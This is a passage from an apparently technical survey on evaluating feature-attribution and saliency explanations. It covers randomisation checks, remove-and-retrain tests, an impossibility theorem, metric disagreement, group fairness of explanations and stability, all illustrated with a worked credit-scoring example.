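If the maps stay similar, the method fails. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The new network could only guess on unseen images, so a map that looks the same for both networks cannot reflect any real relation between images and labels.

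The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights the broad regions that matter to a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed in the first test, no matter how much of the network was random.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The method sums gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input, then multiplies them by the difference between the two images. On one large network, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. Multiplying by the image difference puts the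 picture into the map, so an outline can remain even when the gradients are random.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which produces very similar pictures without using a model or training data. The lender's equivalent would be a method that lists whatever problems an applicant has. It would give X the explanation (1, 1, 1) even if someone replaced the weights 0.50 and 0.20 with random numbers. Baseline Shapley passes the test because X's Shapley values would change with the weights.

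Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had confounded the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a map that highlights it could be right for both networks. They proposed measuring the effect of training across several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x) over tasks t

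The original test compares saliency maps from a trained network with those from an untrained one, using only the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added other tasks, such as detecting whether the bottom half of a digit is missing, or naming a shape drawn into the picture rather than naming the digit. On these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of an untrained network. They concluded that the test, when performed carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

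Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Their experiments also don't overturn the original finding that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for an ordinary image classifier whether or not it has been trained. The map is therefore not evidence of what the network learned, even if it highlights the right object. Yona and Greenfeld did refute the stronger conclusion that the method never responds to the model.

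The outcome of the test also depends on how researchers rescale the maps, the order in which they randomise the layers and how they measure similarity. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) cites studies of these effects led by Alexander Binder and by Anna Hedström.

Some researchers conclude too much when a method passes the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own maps, found low similarity, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that generated random noise, using the network's parameters only as the seed, would also produce dissimilar maps.

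A method that passes a test on one model may not pass it on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) therefore tested detectors and explanation methods in combination. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a tool for reading a model's neurons, says users must repeat nine checks for every new model and should not read any of the output if either of two null tests fails.

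### Removing features and retraining

Deletion metrics confront a model with inputs unlike anything it has seen. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed to avoid this with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Remove the top t% of pixels from each image according to its map.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered images.
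4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way, and repeat for larger values of t.

If the maps identify the pixels that carry the information, accuracy should fall quickly. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports such a fall for both methods it examined and counts it as a pass.

ROAR cannot score a single map, because the new classifier's accuracy depends on the maps for all the training images. In a training set of a million images, replacing one good map with a bad one would make no measurable difference to that accuracy. The map is also supposed to explain a decision made by the original classifier, not the new one.

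The second problem can mislead evaluators even when they are testing a method rather than a single explanation. In the earlier example, low income and renting always occur together in the lender's records, and the model ignores renting, so a faithful method would name income. After the evaluator removes income and retrains, the new model can learn the same thing from renting and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would count income as unimportant. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining data contain enough information to predict the label, which they may do even if the original model used the removed features.

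### Planting the answer

If researchers build the task or the model themselves, they can know in advance what a correct explanation has to contain. Yona and Greenfeld built a task in which each input was two small photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and acorn and one from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A network can reach high accuracy only if it uses that photograph, so a correct saliency map has to highlight it. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted it in Yona and Greenfeld's examples.

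This guarantee is only as strong as the network's accuracy. The networks for digits and added shapes reached 0.99, but the one for the paired photographs reached about 0.77. It was wrong on almost a quarter of the test cases, and the design can't show what the network relied on in those. This problem doesn't arise when the developer's own code determines which attribute decides the case, as in the deceptive models by Dylan Slack and colleagues.

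Planted answers usually show whether a feature mattered, but not how much it contributed. The lender's formula is completely known, yet it does not determine how to divide the 0.50 between X's low income and short credit history. A benchmark that scores methods on exact numbers therefore needs a rule for dividing such amounts, and it will favour methods that use the same rule.

It is also uncertain whether results carry over to ordinary models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) scored methods on synthetic and real data by how well a model's predictions could be rebuilt from the explanations. The methods included SHAP and partial dependence, which plots the model's average prediction against one feature at a time. SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average,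 but higher on 12 of 13 real datasets, by an average of 0.096. Someone choosing between the two from these designs alone would have picked the worse method for the real data.

The reversal occurred because these synthetic features, unlike real ones, did not depend on one another. A planted benchmark is more informative when it shares the properties of the real case that affect the method, but researchers often do not know in advance which properties those are.

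### Axioms and an impossibility theorem

Developers often choose SHAP or Integrated Gradients because every explanation these methods produce has certain properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two of these properties. Here, φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, f is the model, x is the input, and μ is the baseline, which may be one reference input or a distribution of them.

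completeness: φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − mean of f(X) for X drawn from μ

linearity: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then φⱼ is the attribution that xⱼ would get if fⱼ were the whole model

Completeness is the efficiency axiom with a more general baseline. Linearity here is narrower than the Shapley axiom of the same name because it applies only to models whose features do not interact.

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant might want to know whether paying off some debt would lower the risk score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the score rises with debt near this applicant" and "the score falls with debt near this applicant". The user has to choose on the basis of the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity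 is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model in the relevant class for which the user's rule does worst. For any complete and linear method, and any rule the user might adopt,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which ignores the explanation, achieves 0.5 on both and so does as well as this limit allows.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes being considered. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bends elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption, but a class of only linear models does not.

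The theorem would apply to a debt feature, though it does not apply to the lender's three yes-or-no features. Suppose an applicant owes 6,000, the baseline is no debt, and debt does not interact with any other feature. One model adds 0.05 to the score for every thousand owed. Another adds 0.10 per thousand up to 4,000 and then subtracts 0.05 for each further thousand. Both add 0.30 for this applicant, so every complete and linear method attributes 0.30 to debt in both models. But if the applicant pays off 1,000, the first score falls by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.05. The general proof works the same way. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, it changes the model somewhere between the baseline and the applicant until the feature receives that attribution.

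The theorem is about the worst case across a class of models, so it does not show that a rule fails on the particular model a lender uses. If the lender had restricted its model so that more debt could never lower the score, it would already know the direction of debt's effect, because the second model would not be in the class. Without such knowledge about its model, the lender cannot learn the direction from the attribution.

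Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at less extreme cases. For a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for the feature's effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell the direction of a feature's effect, and to tell whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. These experiments are stronger evidence about practice than the theorem, although they concern only these two uses of attributions.

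Their alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, draw n random values of the feature near the applicant's, run the model on each, and report sensitivity if any output changes by more than ε. If the feature has no effect, this never raises a false alarm. If L limits how steeply the output can change and δ is the size of the range, the procedure has

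sensitivity = 1 − ( 1 − 2ε / (Lδ) )ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs achieve 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features need about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. That is feasible for one contested decision on a fast model, but 10,000 letters would need 200 million runs.

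### Why method rankings conflict

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tabulates 18 earlier studies that evaluated saliency methods on images. Most covered only a few methods with a handful of metrics, and some methods, such as GradCAM, did well in one study and badly in another. The paper's benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations in all. None of the earlier studies had tested Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP that averages over many baselines, but in LATEC it was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness.

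The benchmark's 11 faithfulness metrics often disagree. On images, two rank guided backpropagation first of the 17 methods, while a third ranks it last. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics' ranks for a method were closer together than random ranks would be. Averaged over methods, this was true in only 44% of cases. The figure was 100% for Expected Gradients and 0% for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

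The methods' rankings were fairly similar across datasets and network architectures, although they changed a great deal between images, volumes and point clouds. A developer can therefore learn something from a benchmark on similar data. However, Klein and colleagues compared the methods only with one another and did not test how faithful any of them is in absolute terms, so the best of the 17 could still be inadequate for the lender's purpose.

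Even a single metric leaves enough freedom to change the winner. Wickstrøm and colleagues used a common test that removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. They varied how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with and whether to rescale the attributions, using only options that are common in the literature. These are their scores on handwritten digits when only the replacement changes:

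| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The gradient scores best with noise, and layer-wise relevance propagation scores best with blurring. On a dataset of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods score best by changing the settings. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the gradient had the best score before and after each manipulation, though sometimes by very little. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. By average rank, the gradient came last of the three on ImageNet. Averaging makes it harder to pick a setting that favors a particular method, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

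### A poor explanation or a model that does not add up

A low score can also come from the model. Attributions that people add together cannot fully describe a model whose features interact, and most metrics do not separate this from a fault in the method. Selbæk and Hammer designed their test partly to make that distinction. For attributions such as SHAP values, it works as follows:

1. For each feature, sort many training cases by the value of the feature and average its attributions within bins. This gives one curve per feature.
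2. To predict the model's output for a new case, read off the value of each curve and add them up, together with a constant.
3. Compare these predictions with the model's real outputs on unseen data.

The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictions reproduce. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The procedure adjusts only the constant, so a clever predictor cannot make up for a bad explanation.

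The study compared four methods in 1,040 cells, one for each combination of 13 real datasets, four types of model and 20 ways of splitting each dataset. The average scores were 0.798 for SHAP, 0.713 for accumulated local effects (a variant of partial dependence designed for dependent features), 0.702 for partial dependence and 0.540 for LIME. Within each cell, the ranking of the methods agreed only moderately with the rankings from faithfulness correlation (average rank correlation 0.45) and infidelity (0.43).

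To interpret a score, Selbæk and Hammer compare it with the share of the model's variation that is additive. They proved that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the model, so no additive explanation can score higher. The lender's model is small enough to calculate this ceiling, which is 0.73 if the three problems are independent and each affects half of the applicants. The best additive summary cannot represent the OR, so it predicts 0.925 for X and 0.675 for Y, although the model gives both 0.80. A method that scored 0.72 on this model would have almost no room for improvement, but the same score on a purely additive model would indicate a fault in the explanations.

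The ceiling holds only for independent features. On the real datasets, 48% of the scores for methods other than partial dependence exceeded it, so there it is only a useful comparison. The curves also average over many cases. Even if the induced predictor scored low, X's own Shapley values would still add up exactly to the 0.70 being explained.

Selbæk and Hammer used the same curves to test the metrics. They damaged explanations by known amounts and counted how often each metric rated the intact version better. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time and their own test 97%, a difference too small to separate them. Infidelity usually rated the intact explanation better than one with added noise, but did so only 35% of the time when the values within each curve were shuffled. Metrics that reward short or concentrated explanations rated the damaged ones better more often than not. Some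 of the conflict between rankings therefore comes from metrics that cannot distinguish a worthless explanation from a good one, and averaging over more metrics would not remove it.

### The argument from counterexample

Critics of a method often present a case in which it gives a clearly wrong explanation. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A method is universally faithful only if every explanation it produces is faithful.
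2. For this model and this input, the method produces an unfaithful explanation.
3. People should not rely on a method that is not universally faithful.

The first two premises establish that the method is not always faithful, since one unfaithful explanation is enough to show this. The second premise depends on a standard of faithfulness, so it needs some care. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some of these disproofs assume that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Anyone who rejects this assumption can accept the example and still deny that the explanation was unfaithful.

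The practical conclusion, that nobody should use the method, rests on the third premise, which is much too strong. The method that removes one feature at a time from the lender's model fails for X, whose income and credit history are both bad. But the model has only eight possible applicants, and for the six who do not have both problems, the method's attributions correctly predict the result of every possible deletion. Y is one of those six, so X's case shows that the method is not faithful for every applicant but is not evidence against Y's explanation.

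Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring a method's faithfulness by degree. They suggest grading it by model and task, since a method might be unreliable for question answering but good enough for classifying film reviews. Another option they suggest is to grade it by region of the input space, down to a single input. They give no formula for these grades and leave that as a challenge to the field.

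The lender can draw the boundary between X and Y because it can read its own formula. With a large neural network, nobody knows in advance where a method stops working, so an evaluator has to find out by testing explanations of inputs near the one being explained. A method's grade over a broad region also depends on how common each kind of case is. The one-at-a-time method is right for six of the eight possible applicants, but if most of the people the lender refuses have both low income and a short credit history, it will be wrong in most of the letters.

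### What the results imply for one explanation

| Evidence | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation check | The explanation probably depends on what the model learned, but may still be wrong | The explanation is no evidence of what the model learned, but may still be right |
| ROAR | The method tends to find informative features; this explanation remains untested | The features may have had substitutes in the data; this explanation remains untested |
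| Planted answer | The method can find this kind of answer, which helps if the real model is similar | The same error is likely wherever the real model has the same structure |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference from the baseline | The attributions cannot be shares of that difference |
| Direct query | The claim is true of this model and the tested inputs | The claim is false, whatever the method's record |

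The impossibility theorem does not fit the table because it is not a test that a method can pass. It identifies conclusions that the lender should leave out of a letter unless the lender has other knowledge of the model or has run the model on the changed application.

The lender's two methods show how much an evaluation of a method can differ from an evaluation of one of its explanations. The method that lists an applicant's problems fails the randomisation check, but its explanation for Y correctly identifies low income and the missed payment as raising the score. Baseline Shapley passes the check and is complete, but the 0.25 it assigns to X's low income does not mean that earning more would help.

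## What a method's average score says about a single explanation

Most people who rely on an explanation never test it. They hear that its method did well in some evaluation and assume that the explanation in front of them is probably good too. The inference runs:

1. On average, the method's explanations scored well in some population of cases.
2. This case comes from that population.
3. Nothing known sets this case apart from the others.
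4. So this explanation is probably good.

This reasoning is common and often sensible, but the lender's applicants show how it can go wrong. Suppose that 90% of them are like Y and 10% are like X, and that the lender scores its Shapley explanations by faithfulness correlation, removing one feature at a time. Explanations for Y's type score +1 and those for X's type score −1, so the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80, a score that no individual explanation gets. Someone who picks a letter at random and knows nothing about the applicant can be 90% confident that its explanation has the top score. The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for X and every other applicant of X's type.

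The lender could avoid this mistake because it can read its own formula and see that X is an exception. With a large neural network, a case may have no known differences from the others only because nobody has looked for them.

The assumption that the case comes from the tested population is also wrong more often than it seems. The lender sends letters only to applicants it refuses. If the three problems are independent and each affects half of all applicants, a quarter of all applicants have both low income and a short history, but a third of those refused at the cut-off of 0.50 do. People who contest their letters are an even narrower group, since some complain because the explanation looked wrong.

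That leaves the step from a good average to mostly good explanations.

### Local loss and the share above a threshold

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat an explanation of a yes-or-no decision as a pair: a region R around the input x, and a simple classifier g that imitates the model f inside that region. They measure how well it does so with

local loss at x = probability that g(z) ≠ f(z), for z drawn from the data that fall in R

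An anchor fits this definition because its rule defines the region and g always returns the original decision. The local loss is then 1 minus the rule's precision on real data. If the three problems are independent and each affects half of applicants, the precision of "missed payment" is still 0.75, so its local loss as the reason for X's refusal is 0.25.

To judge the whole method, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg considered averaging the local loss and decided against it, since an average cannot distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. They use a tail share instead:

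share above threshold = probability that the local loss at x is at least γ, for x drawn from the data

The user chooses γ, the loss at which an explanation becomes unacceptable. These three invented methods have the same mean:

| Local losses | Mean | Share at γ = 0.10 | Share at γ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every case | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 in 95% of cases, 1 in 5% | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 0 in half of cases, 0.10 in half | 0.05 | 50% | 0% |

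By Markov's inequality, the share of unacceptable explanations can never exceed the mean divided by γ. With a mean of 0.05 and γ = 0.10, anything from none to half of the explanations may be unacceptable. The same inequality, applied to the gap between each correlation and +1, shows that a mean faithfulness correlation of 0.80 allows at most 10% of applicants to score −1, a limit that the lender's population reaches. The share can also mislead when reported at only one threshold, since the second method looks much better than the third at one threshold and worse at the other. Reporting the share at several thresholds takes little extra work and avoids this problem.

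A low local loss is also easy to get. If the region shrinks to the single point x, the loss is 0 and the explanation gives no information beyond the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient, and they separately record how much of the data each region covers. They also concede that Shapley values do not fit their definition, because it is unclear what region or classifier the values correspond to. The lender can still use another score, such as infidelity, to calculate a tail share for its Shapley values, but that share won't identify the bad letters. An outsider who sees only decisions and explanations may need an impractical number of them to estimate the share.

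### Do rankings hold from one image to the next?

Developers often rank methods by their average scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues asked whether such a ranking holds for individual images. They distinguished the fidelity of a method from that of an individual explanation. They observed that existing metrics assess the method, although people who act on a single output need to know about the individual explanation.

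They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 86% accuracy. They then used four methods to make saliency maps for all 10,000 test images: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient), the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance backwards through the layers) and a version of SHAP for neural networks. An edge detector served as a baseline. Three metrics scored every map:

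- Most relevant first: delete up to 100 pixels in order of relevance and average the drop in the model's confidence. A large drop is good.
- Least relevant first: delete pixels in the opposite order. A small drop is good.
- Single-pixel correlation: faithfulness correlation with one pixel deleted at a time, using the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image.

Each metric ran twice, once replacing deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours.

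The 95% confidence intervals around the mean deletion scores were almost too narrow to see on the plots, but scores for individual images were widely spread. The intervals were narrow because, with 10,000 images, the standard error of a mean is only a hundredth of the standard deviation between images. An interval shows how accurately the researchers knew the mean, but any one image's score can still be far from it. Earlier papers had reported only the means.

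To measure agreement between images, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed Krippendorff's α from psychological testing, where it measures whether several raters agree. Each image counts as a rater that ranks the saliency methods:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If every image produces the same ranking, α is 1, and if the rankings are random, it is about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. With only two methods and many images, α is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images that favour the first method. If 90% of images favour it, α is 0.64, just below that threshold.

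| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value in the study was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images. With two methods, 0.48 would mean that the same method ranked higher on about 85% of images, and 0.04 would mean 60%. The numbers do not convert exactly for five methods, but they suggest that the best metric was far from random. A developer choosing one method for thousands of images might accept that level of agreement, but someone with a single image to explain has less reason to.

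Changing the deletion order also reversed the ranking. The gradient multiplied by the input scored best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and replaced with the average colour, but worst when the least relevant pixels were deleted first. In the second case, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector scored best, so an image filter that doesn't use the model outperformed real explanation methods on a test of faithfulness.

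Tomsett and colleagues attributed this partly to the test. Edge-like maps give low relevance to large plain areas, and painting those areas an average colour removes little information. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input can also assign negative relevance, so their "least relevant" pixels were the most negative ones rather than those nearest zero. Both methods did worse than random deletion across the whole test set but better than random on the 1,600 images where the model's confidence was 0.8 or lower.

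For SHAP, the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Since a large drop is good in one test and bad in the other, SHAP tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. A likely reason is that some predictions collapse after almost any deletion. If so, a single map's score depends partly on how fragile the prediction is, regardless of the map's quality.

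Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task, and present the result as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding. The analogy to raters is also flawed, because psychologists' raters assess the same person, whereas each image here gives the methods a different decision to explain. If one method is more faithful for frogs and another for ships, a perfect metric would produce a low α. Scores did vary with the class of image, and Tomsett and colleagues say it is very hard to separate the model, the method and the metric as sources of variation.

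Random colours vary between runs, so scoring the same map repeatedly with fresh ones could measure part of the noise. Tomsett and colleagues dismissed retesting as irrelevant because the network and the methods are deterministic. Yet switching to random colours cut the highest α from 0.48 to 0.22, which looks like noise, although it slightly raised the value for the opposite deletion order. Whether the rankings differ because of noise or real variation, the average ranking is a weak guide to the best explanation of a particular image. The evaluator needs a better metric or more samples if the cause is noise, and has to test the methods on the image in question if the variation is real.

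Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, reused these reliability tests and found much better agreement in some settings. They arranged photographs in two-by-two mosaics, two from a target class and two from other classes, and asked how much of a map's positive relevance fell on the target photographs. They call this share precision, which is unrelated to the precision of an anchor. These are the α values for the rankings of eight methods by precision:

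| Mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

ResNet50 and VGG11 are image classifiers with 50 and 11 layers. For ResNet50 on ordinary ImageNet classes, the average ranking of explanation methods is a reasonable guide to their ranking on a new mosaic. It is not a reasonable guide for the dog mosaics, but the test itself is doubtful there because the breeds share features, so a faithful map may highlight both.

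A consistent ranking does not guarantee good explanations. Fresz and colleagues found large variation behind their averages, with nearly perfect scores on some mosaics and very poor ones on others. On the cat and car mosaics, there was little agreement across methods on which mosaics were hard, so an evaluator could not just set aside the difficult images. The highest α for ResNet50, 0.98, came from the mountain dogs, on a metric that compares positive with negative relevance. One of the methods hardly ever assigns negative relevance, so the near-perfect agreement may largely reflect a fixed tendency of the methods.

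### Differences between groups of people

A good average can hide bad explanations, and it matters whether some groups of people receive more of them than others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the fidelity of explanations between groups on four datasets from finance, healthcare, law school and criminal justice. Fidelity here means how well the explanation, used as a simple model, reproduces the original model's decisions. Overall fidelity was above 85% on all four datasets. But when LIME explained a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 21.4 percentage points below the average. The worst-served group was not always a minority, so an evaluator can't guess in advance which group it will be. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME got wrong reduced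 the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them.

SHAP showed no gaps in this study when it used all the features, because its attributions then add up to the model's output for everyone. X's and Y's explanations therefore both score perfectly on this measure, despite their opposite faithfulness correlations. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also examined stability, consistency and sparsity, and found SHAP among the methods more likely to treat groups differently, especially when the model was complex and non-linear. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, have since proposed a metric for group differences in stability.

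*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of text, used six attribution methods, five language models and seven metrics, mostly on pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female sentences, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The differences persisted when the researchers trained two models from scratch on balanced data, so they concluded that the explanation methods were partly responsible.

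That conclusion needs some caution because the model's task in half of the main experiments was to identify gender. The two groups were therefore also the two answers, and a classifier can treat its two answers differently even after training on balanced data. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the direction of a difference depended more on the model than on the explanation method. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is also small for an individual. If the scores are normally distributed, a random member of the better-served group has only about a 56% chance of having a higher score than a random member of the other group.

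Group differences can also have causes that an evaluator can observe directly. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into written explanations for people refused credit, promotion or admission, or assigned remedial classes. Some groups received more false statements than others. The researchers traced this to certain feature values that were more common in some groups and led the models to write plausible but false sentences. Using a more faithful language model removed the gap. Differences in tone and in how many features the text covered came from disclosing attributes such as sex or race, and mostly disappeared when the prompt left these out.

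The lender's case is similar. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are young and that 30% of them are of X's type, against 5% of older applicants. The average faithfulness correlation is then 0.40 for the young and 0.90 for the rest, and the overall average is still 0.80. The lender should want to know about this gap. But 0.40 describes a particular young applicant no better than 0.80 did, since each applicant scores either +1 or −1, depending on whether they have both low income and a short credit history.

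Narrowing the population to cases similar to the one at hand helps only if the evaluator judges similarity by the right features, and it leaves fewer tested cases. If an evaluator finds 30 similar cases and all 30 explanations are faithful, the failure rate among such cases could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

### Predicting which explanations are poor

Some researchers train a second model to find the features that distinguish poor explanations. Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model many times, so developers sometimes train an explainer to estimate them in one pass. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) offers two ways to predict when the estimate will be poor. One trains 20 copies of the explainer with different random seeds and measures how much their explanations of the input differ. The other trains a separate network to predict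 the error directly.

The user decides what fraction of cases should keep the cheap explanation. The remaining cases get a weighted mixture of the cheap explanation and a more expensive sampled one, with weights fitted on held-out data. When half of the cases kept the cheap explanation, their average squared error was much lower than the average for all cases:

| Dataset | All cheap explanations | Selected half |
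|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| News (article shares) | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

The selection measures error as distance from carefully computed Shapley values, so it can miss explanations that do badly on other tests. X's Shapley values are exact, so their error is 0, and the system would keep X's explanation however badly it does on one-at-a-time deletions. The figure for the selected half is also still an average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have narrowed the population to cases where the fast explainer usually does well, which makes it safer to infer from the average how good a single explanation is, but that inference is still needed.

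*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a system, REX, that withholds the decision as well as the explanation. If the lender used REX and it predicted a poor explanation for X, a loan officer would decide the application. REX learns from explanations labelled good or poor. For five datasets, the researchers labelled an explanation good if it was plausible and was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable. REX's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random good explanation above a random poor one, was between 0.67 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing.

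These scores somewhat overstate REX's performance, because its inputs include each explanation's measured faithfulness and stability, and the labels are based partly on those same measurements and partly on simulated judgements. When the labels came from real people's ratings of 1,050 explanations of predictions about football shots, the AUROC fell to 0.64. People rated whether they agreed with each explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

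Neither the model's confidence nor the input's similarity to the training data is good evidence that a case is ordinary and its explanation typical of the method. Stradiotti and colleagues tested both signals as simpler systems in their comparison. On a dataset about sleep, ranking explanations by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.24, so confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Ranking them by similarity gave 0.54. On the football ratings, confidence gave 0.46 and similarity gave 0.39.

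### Combining a method's record with a check

An evaluator who has both a method's record and a test of the particular explanation can combine them with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 80% of a method's explanations are faithful, and that a check flags 70% of the unfaithful ones but also wrongly flags 20% of the faithful ones. Among 1,000 explanations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
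| Unfaithful | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Faithful | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share unfaithful | 47% | 8.6% | 20% |

Passing the check lowers the risk that an explanation is unfaithful from 20% to 8.6%. A flag raises it to 47%, so a flagged explanation is still slightly more likely to be faithful than not. If the lender withheld every flagged letter, it would hold back 160 faithful explanations to stop 140 unfaithful ones.

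The same check means something different for a method with another record:

| Method's share of faithful explanations | Unfaithful if flagged | Unfaithful if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 27% |
| 80% | 47% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 1.9% |

A flagged explanation from the best of these methods is less likely to be unfaithful than an unflagged one from the worst. An evaluator needs both the check's result and the method's record to see this.

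The calculation needs three numbers that are hard to get. Counting how many unfaithful explanations the check catches requires knowing which explanations are faithful. In practice, that means using models with planted answers, and the results may not carry over to the lender's model. The numbers also have to hold for the kind of case being judged. Suppose all 60 missed explanations belong to a group of 100 applicants whose unfaithful explanations the check can never detect. The other 40 applicants have faithful explanations, and the check flags 8 of those. Of the 92 explanations that pass in this group, 60 are unfaithful, or 65%. The overall figure of 8.6% is still correct, but it would badly mislead anyone in the group.

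A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two checks have the same error rates and their errors are independent, an explanation that passes both has a 3.4% chance of being unfaithful. If the second check misses exactly the unfaithful explanations that the first one missed, the chance stays at 8.6%. Two deletion metrics that use the same baseline are likely to share many of their mistakes, so an evaluator should not multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

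## Stability of an explanation and stability of a method

Rerunning an explanation method needs no known right answer, so developers often check whether an explanation stays the same. What they learn depends on what they change between runs:

| What changes | Common measure | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Overlap between reruns, or an interval around each attribution | One explanation, and whether another run would have returned it |
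| The input | Change in the explanation per unit of change in the input | The method's behaviour near one input |
| The trained model | Top features in common, or rank correlation | How much the reasons depend on which model the developer trained |
| The method or its settings | The same measures | How much the methods' assumptions matter for this input |

Averaging over many inputs gives a method-level score for the seed and the input.

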